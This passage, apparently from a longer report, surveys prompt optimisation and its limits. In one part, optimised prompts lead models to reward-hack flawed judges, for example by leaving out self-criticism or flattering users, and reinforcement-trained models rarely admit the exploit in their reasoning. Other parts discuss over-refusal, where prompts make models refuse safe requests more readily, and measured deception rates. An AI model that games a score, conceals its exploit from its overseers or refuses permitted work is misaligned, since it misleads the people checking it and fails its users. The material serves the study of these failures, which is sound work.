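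For cases in which a model had used the exploit, Biddulph and Carroll then had GPT-5 judge whether the prompt, or the trained model's written reasoning, revealed the intention to do so. Among models that exploited the score often, GEPA's prompts revealed it more consistently than the trained models' reasoning in all three environments. The difference was largest in Word Chain, where prompts from searches that encouraged exploits revealed it in 93% of cases and the trained models' reasoning did in 1%. In Targeted Sycophancy, the reasoning of the trained models that exploited most revealed it in about 45% of cases. The gap was smaller in Hinted MMLU, where Qwen tends to mention hints in its reasoning even without training.

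GPT-5's labelling doesn't seem to explain the result. Two people labelled 120 items each, and GPT-5 agreed with them 88% of the time. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with GPT-5 on 4% of prompts and 18% of reasoning texts. Using Claude's labels would raise the 45% to about 75%, still below the figure for prompts.

A more serious objection is that the result is partly circular, because three of the four versions of GEPA told the proposers to write any exploit that would raise the reward. This instruction was added because the proposers seemed reluctant to suggest exploits. Prompts from ordinary GEPA, which lacked the instruction, still stated the exploit about as often in Hinted MMLU. But in each of the other two environments, only one of ordinary GEPA's nine runs led the model to use the exploit more than 60% of the time. In Word Chain, the prompts from that run revealed the exploit in 32% of cases,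 far less than 93% but far more than the 1% for trained models.

This tendency to leave exploits out of prompts helps a firm whose judge has a fault, because the search may never exploit it. It also makes prompt search less reliable for finding faults in a score, since the proposer may have missed an exploit or left it out of the prompt.

### Removing passages and shortening prompts

A prompt can also be edited, which is much harder with behaviour stored in weights. Biddulph and Carroll gave Gemini 3 Pro each optimised prompt and a description of the exploit, and told it to delete any text that encouraged the exploit. In all three environments, this lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and made exploitation less frequent. They report that the edited prompts kept their legitimate improvements.

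The Word Chain results are less impressive when the true reward is split into its parts.

| Word Chain prompts | True reward | Exploited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After GEPA | 0.392 | 47.0 |
| Edited with a description of the exploit | 0.492 | 24.7 |
| Edited with a general definition of reward hacking | 0.412 | 43.4 |

Half of this true reward is for self-criticism, and the exploit is to leave it out. The drop from 47.0% to 24.7% therefore adds about 0.11 by itself. That is slightly more than the entire gain of 0.10, so the edit restored the self-criticism but didn't improve the chains.

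With only a general definition, the editor left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique". It had no access to the user messages, in which users always ask for a critique. In the other two environments, where the exploits are easier to recognise, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. An editor, human or not, should therefore see typical user messages as well as the prompt.

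Long prompts are harder to check because many of their instructions do nothing. To shorten them, Gemini 3 Pro divided each prompt into segments and proposed five sets of segments to delete at each of 20 steps. A program tested every shortened prompt and kept those that no other version beat on both length and reward. The Word Chain prompt in the table of best prompts went from 1,787 characters to 663, and its proxy reward rose from 0.63 to 0.65. The Targeted Sycophancy prompt went from 3,537 characters to 1,927, and its proxy reward fell from 0.83 to 0.76.

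Shortening a prompt rarely deleted the description of an exploit while leaving the behaviour. In every environment, prompts could be cut by more than half, keep at least 95% of their reward and still describe the exploit as often as before. However, testing 100 shortened versions on 100 examples each takes 10,000 rollouts, ten times as many as the GEPA searches that produced the prompts. For a single prompt, the firm could delete one suspicious paragraph at a time and rerun the test.

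### What reading a prompt can establish

Biddulph (2026) explains the intuition behind the method in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a summary of an earlier version of the study. GEPA changes only the prompt, so any strategy it learns has to be there. But the model's behaviour can fail to match the prompt's wording in several ways, and Biddulph and Carroll report examples of most of them.

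A prompt can contain an exploit that the model doesn't carry out. In one kind of Hinted MMLU question, the hint was an earlier answer in the conversation, and the user told the model not to rely on it. Optimised prompts included an instruction to repeat that answer anyway, but Qwen often obeyed the user instead. When Biddulph and Carroll deleted the user's instruction, the average reward with one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

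The model can also behave badly in a way that the prompt never mentions. In an early version of Word Chain, the user's request for criticism was weaker, and Qwen rarely criticised its own chains whatever the system prompt was. The search didn't need to add an instruction against criticism, so the prompt looked harmless. This is a problem for the firm, because a model that already guesses confidently can keep doing so under a prompt that never mentions confidence.

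A few prompts encouraged an exploit indirectly. One called for jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the model then supported users' delusions with pseudoscience. Another banned weak links but required chains of exactly three words, and the model typically used a weak link without admitting it. Most of these indirect cases were remnants the editing model had missed. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice such lines. That seems plausible for the jargon, but less so for the two rules, which each look sensible.

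Biddulph and Carroll also studied only one task model, and only exploits simple enough to carry out without reasoning. They expect more complicated exploits, such as those in programming tasks, to show up in a model's reasoning too, so prompts may have less of an advantage there. In two of the three environments, reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward more than any prompt did, although it used roughly 20 to 160 times as many rollouts. A readable prompt may therefore leave out exploits that a trained model would learn. Even the true rewards were stand-ins for desirable behaviour. The one for Targeted Sycophancy favours always sending users to another person, which Biddulph and Carroll say would be undesirable in practice.

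Readability still helps, because the firm has one document to check instead of thousands of reasoning texts. Anyone who opened Wahi's empty scoring guide would have seen the problem at once. But reading the prompt shows what it asks for, and the firm also needs to know what the model does. The instruction to "give every customer a clear, definite answer" sounds like good advice, and a manager could well approve it. Only checking the drafts against the order records would reveal the false replies.

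That check should use a different standard from the one the search maximised. As Wahi explains, a second judge model may help, but it can favour the same styles as the first. The firm should also be careful about using what it reads in the prompts to filter candidates during the search. If a program rejected every candidate that openly described an exploit, prompts that encouraged the exploit indirectly could still survive, and reading the final prompt would be a less reliable way to tell what the search had found.

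## What a prompt can and cannot make a deployed model do

Even with correct labels and a faithful score, a search can only find the best prompt, and the best prompt may not be good enough. The model may lack an ability the task needs, or it may follow the prompt in 99 conversations out of 100 when the firm needs 9,999 out of 10,000.

### One message or every message

For a single input, a prompt can get almost any answer out of a model. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied this with control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines. For a starting text x, they define the reachable set R_k(x) as all the outputs that the model will give if the right prompt of at most k tokens comes before x. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of texts x and desired outputs y if

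Pr[ y is not in R_k(x) ] ≤ ε

"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" searched for prompts that would make three open models continue Wikipedia passages with a chosen token. Prompts of up to ten tokens could produce the passage's real next token at least 97% of the time, and any of the model's 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. Sometimes four tokens were enough to make one of the least likely continuations the most likely.

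But Bhargava and colleagues looked for a new prompt for each passage, and only one token of output counted. The firm needs one prompt for all its messages, which is much harder. Each message has a prompt that produces the correct answer, either "Answer 'urgent'" or "Answer 'not urgent'", but neither prompt makes the model sort the messages.

### Theorems about a single prompt

Yu and colleagues study this harder problem. They fix the weights of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, and put the same prompt p before every question in a finite set. The prompt solves the set with loss α if the average of −ln(probability of the correct answer) is at most α. With one question and α at 0.1, the model must give the correct answer with a probability of at least 90%. They also limit the prompt's length:

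len(p) ≤ c · A^d

Here A is the length of the longest answer, and c and d are positive constants.

Their first theorem shows that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question, so a fast method that always worked would also solve a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a transformer built for the purpose, so it covers the worst case, and suitable prompts for real models may be easier to find. The firm also needs only a better prompt, not the best one. OPRO and GEPA aren't guaranteed to find the best prompt, but the theorem doesn't mean that they will do badly.

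The second theorem shows that, for some sets of questions, there is no transformer that prompts within the length limit can steer to every possible set of answers. This result depends on allowing answers of unlimited length. For answers with a maximum length, Yu and colleagues prove that if no question is the beginning of another, someone who knew the questions in advance could build a transformer that the right prompt would steer to any set of answers. The firm's answers are short, but nobody built its model around its messages, so neither result shows what the firm can do with prompts.

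The remaining theorems are about prompt length. A transformer computes each new token from a weighted mix of the tokens before it. In the proofs, a short prompt (d below 1) makes up less and less of that mix as the answer grows, so its effect on the later parts fades. With a very long prompt (d above 1), the question becomes a tiny part of the input, and the model gives the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. A prompt whose length grows in proportion to the answer (d = 1) can avoid both problems, though the proof covers only specially constructed transformers.

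These results don't show how long a prompt must be for the effects to appear in an actual model, and that length may be well above the model's input limit. The result on short prompts also concerns the average loss per token. A prompt that changes only the first few tokens of a long answer barely changes that average, but it can still determine which answer the model gives. For example, once a reply has started in French, the model tends to continue in French.

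Yu and colleagues illustrate the theorems with 90 problems from three years of AIME. The table shows how many each model solved on the first attempt.

| Text before each problem | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Request for a strict step-by-step proof | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for that problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

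Each hint summarised its problem's solution in about a tenth of the length. The third row therefore shows that models can use a hint, but it doesn't show that a prompt could help with problems nobody has solved for them. With all 90 hints in one prompt, the models sometimes applied the wrong one but still solved far more problems than without hints, so the added text did not stop them from attending to the questions. The experiment also tested only one short prompt, whereas GEPA's instructions raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 by 10 points.

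### Old skills and new ones

Another line of theory treats a prompt as evidence about which task the model is facing. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, start from the result that a network trained to predict sequences from many tasks comes to behave like an ideal Bayesian reasoner. In effect, it gives each task a probability and updates it on what it reads:

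P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task)

If the training covered a task, a long enough prompt can raise the probability the network assigns to that task, P(task), to nearly 1. If the task requires behaviour unlike anything in the training, P(task) is 0 and no prompt can raise it.

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on small networks they had trained to predict flips of coins with random biases. After h heads and t tails, the best estimate of the chance of heads is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). A prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails gives 21/102, or 20.6%, which prepares the network for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. In a harder task, each sequence comes from one of two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. No series of flips can prepare the network for only those two biases. Fifty heads and fifty tails, for example, prepare it for a fair coin instead. Even soft prompts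 could not fully adapt the networks to this task, but changing the weights could.

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) find a similar limit in how transformers work. They prove that soft prompts, which are less restricted than ordinary prompts, can still do strictly less than full fine-tuning, because they can't change how much attention the model gives each part of the input relative to the others.

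These limits are hard to apply to a commercial model. Genewein and colleagues point out that its training distribution is known only indirectly, so it is difficult to say which tasks are new to it. A language model can also read a sentence explaining that there are two coins, which the small networks could not do. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025), another study of small predictors, warns that such results cannot accurately predict the behaviour of full-scale language models. The theory still supports the rule of thumb that prompts are better at bringing out abilities than at creating them, which fits GPT-4o Mini's failure to improve at chess.

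### Truthful answers and informative ones

When a prompt is meant to improve behaviour rather than accuracy, it may rely on the model's ability to recognise what it doesn't know. Zhou and colleagues ran an early search of this kind with APE on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from models. They looked for one instruction that would work across all 38 subject categories, using 100 questions for the search and the other 717 for testing. InstructGPT wrote 200 candidate instructions, and two models fine-tuned for the purpose graded the answers, one for truth and the other for informativeness.

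APE's instructions led to more answers that were both true and informative than a human-written prompt did, although that prompt was not carefully chosen. The best instructions tended to make the model either very truthful or very informative.

| Policy | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Decline a random half | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Decline everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
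| Decline only the 40 it would get wrong | 100 | 60 | 60 |

An instruction can easily move a model among the first three policies. Most users would want the fourth, but the model can follow it only if it can tell which of its answers are wrong. The combined score is also the same for the first and fourth policies, because it counts a false answer and "No comment" as equally bad. A firm that loses money on false answers should score them lower than refusals.

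### Searching for better conduct

Later methods use more detailed scores. In *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (2024), the search picks grading criteria to suit each question and revises a system prompt that starts as "You are a helpful assistant." *MAC* (2026) searches over a list of written rules. One agent does the task under the current rules, a second reviews the errors and decides whether to add, change or remove a rule, and others draft the wording. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) uses GEPA on questions that may rest on a false assumption. Its validation set has 50 questions with a false assumption and 50 without, so a prompt that makes the model dispute everything will do badly on the 50 without.

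There is little evidence that a search can make a model safer. *SafeTune* (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined three fixed system prompts with various sampling settings and looked for replies that were harmless but relevant. Harmful replies became rarer, but the test covered one model with 0.8 billion weights and two harmful requests, each with its own search. The repetition penalty mattered more than any other setting, including the system prompt.

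There is more evidence on sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models endorse the actions of users who ask for personal advice. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA found no better instruction in about 8,000 scoring calls. Training the weights with the paper's method, PlurPO, worked better. The model lists the people affected by the user's problem, writes several replies, and judges which replies each of those people would reject. Training then makes the replies that nobody rejects more likely. Over four models, the average gap between the models' endorsement rate and that of human advisers fell from 17.8 points to 8.0. When users stated an intention to cause harm, endorsement fell from 34.4% to 3.4%.

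The models could already write some of these better replies, though, since PlurPO gets part of its training data by prompting the same model to answer from another person's point of view. GEPA may have failed because it had to find a single instruction for all the questions, or because it searched badly.

Prompts have reduced sycophancy in newer models. *FIGS* (2026) tests multi-turn conversations and also checks that the model still offers support where the user deserves it. *FIGS* tuned a prompt by hand to balance both aims, and sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 24.9% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 8.2% with GPT-6 Astra. A blunter prompt that stressed facts lowered it by a further 5 to 18 points, but the models then failed the support check in 8% to 42% of cases, compared with at most 2% under the balanced prompt. The balanced prompt may do less well elsewhere, because *FIGS* tuned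 it on the benchmark's own marking scheme.

Solved examples can help too. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026), adding examples in which a model corrects a mistaken user reduced sycophancy by 13.4 points on average.

### More refusals or better ones

A model that refuses harmful requests more often may have become better at recognising them, or it may be refusing all requests more often. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, distinguished between these possibilities in 13 models. They wrote system prompts with eight different priorities, such as refusing, answering or asking for clarification, and tested them on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look harmful.

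Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Signal detection theory then defines two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. Average c fell from 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering to 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. At a d′ of 2.37, roughly the average, this drop would raise the refusal rate from 74% to 81% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d′, which depended mostly on the model. More explicit instructions also made the models refuse more readily without significantly improving d′.

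A search that scores only refusals of harmful requests can therefore succeed by making the model generally more cautious. Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest judging candidates on both quantities. They tested only fixed prompts, not a search, so an optimiser might find a prompt that raises d′. They also tested their three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the others.

Training can aim directly at making a model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) note that ordinary safety training often causes needless refusals. They train a model to explore harmful lines of reasoning before it gives a safe answer, and report that this improves its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart.

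Training does not always work either. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B's deception rate went from 21% to 18% with one kind of honesty training and to 17% with another. The intervals around these changes range from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of more than 10.

### How closely models follow a system prompt

In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, prompts changed how often a behaviour occurred but did not guarantee it. Prompts that stressed asking for clarification raised the share of replies that did so from 32.3% to 47.4%. Prompts that ranked the system prompt above the user's instructions raised the share of replies that visibly respected this order from 1.3% to 9.1%, and prompts that stressed refusal raised refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%. Many requests gave the model no reason to refuse or to ask, so these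 percentages do not measure how often it obeyed the prompt. They are also rough, since a language model labelled each reply from the reply alone, and a human rater agreed with only 69% of the 105 labels checked.

Each of those prompts had one priority, whereas a deployed system prompt usually contains many rules. If a model follows each of 20 rules 98% of the time, and its lapses are independent, it follows all 20 in only

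0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

of replies. Long conversations add up in the same way. A model that keeps to its prompt in 99.9% of turns will slip at least once in about 5% of 50-turn conversations. Real lapses are unlikely to be independent, so these figures only illustrate the problem. A model may break several rules at once, or keep breaking one after a user has talked it into doing so.

A system prompt can also fail when the user's instructions conflict with it. Gupta and Tanwisuth cite IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions, as evidence that models often fail to follow the higher-priority instruction. For example, the Qwen model ignored its optimised prompt when the user told it not to rely on an earlier answer. A search will reveal this weakness only if its examples include users who contradict the system prompt.

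### Failures too rare to affect the score

Some failures matter even if they are very rare. Suppose the model also answers customers, and the firm wants to know how often it promises a refund that the firm doesn't owe. If it does so with probability p on each independent test, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

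After 300 tests without a false promise, the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean 1,000 false promises in 100,000 queries. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a false promise. With GPT-5.5 and the short replies priced earlier, the model calls for those tests would cost about $140. But staff who spent a minute checking each reply would need 500 hours, which would cost $15,000.

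The bound also assumes that whoever checks the replies spots every failure. If they miss half of the failures, the firm needs twice as many tests. The bound assumes too that the tests resemble real queries, and this assumption fails when some users deliberately look for weaknesses.

An average score gives the search almost no information about such cases. If prompt A leads to a false promise once in 1,000 messages and prompt B once in 10,000, their expected scores differ by 0.09 points, while the standard error of the firm's comparison on 100 messages is 4 points. About 90% of the time, neither prompt produces a false promise on any of the 100. If A then gets one more routine message right than B, it scores a full point higher and the search chooses it.

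A heavy penalty for false promises doesn't solve this, because it has no effect if the sample contains none. Text feedback doesn't either, because the proposer can only diagnose failures that occur in the sample. The search may even remove a safeguard such as the rule "Never promise a refund". If no validation message tests that rule, deleting it doesn't lower the score, and a method that favours short prompts will tend to delete it.

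The firm can learn much more by testing the dangerous cases separately. If 1 message in 1,000 reports a gas leak, a random sample of 300 will probably contain none. The firm could instead write 300 realistic gas-leak reports and test the prompt on those. If the model catches all of them, it probably misses at most 1% of such reports, which is 1 in 100,000 of all messages. This works only for dangers that the firm has thought of, and only if its invented reports resemble real ones.

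### What other controls add

Fine-tuning can change abilities and tendencies that a prompt can't, but a fine-tuned model still needs testing, because the 3/n rule applies to it too. Output filters and human review instead catch some bad replies before they reach the customer.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 draft replies are bad, and a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the good ones. Ten bad replies get through, which cuts the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Staff must review 2,088 flagged drafts, of which only 90 are bad. At a minute each, this takes about 35 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours to read everything. The firm must also test the filter, and a filter that uses a similar language model may miss the same cases the task model gets wrong.

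For actions that a program can recognise, ordinary code gives more certainty than a prompt. A payment system programmed to reject refunds above $100 that a manager hasn't approved will do so whatever the model writes, but the model can still promise a larger refund in its reply.

Prompt search has advantages that these controls lack. A filter can block a bad reply but can't write a better one, and reviewers need time to rewrite each reply. A better prompt improves ordinary replies for a small extra cost per query. The firm can switch to a new prompt with the next request and switch back just as quickly if complaints arrive. It can also do this with a closed model whose provider doesn't offer fine-tuning.

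A firm can also combine search with training. In one version of their experiment, Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA's proposer examples of high-scoring answers from a model they had trained by reinforcement learning. They report that this produced a prompt that people can read and that gives some of the performance of training. The firm could do this with an open model and then try the prompt on its closed one, but it would have to check that the gains carry over.
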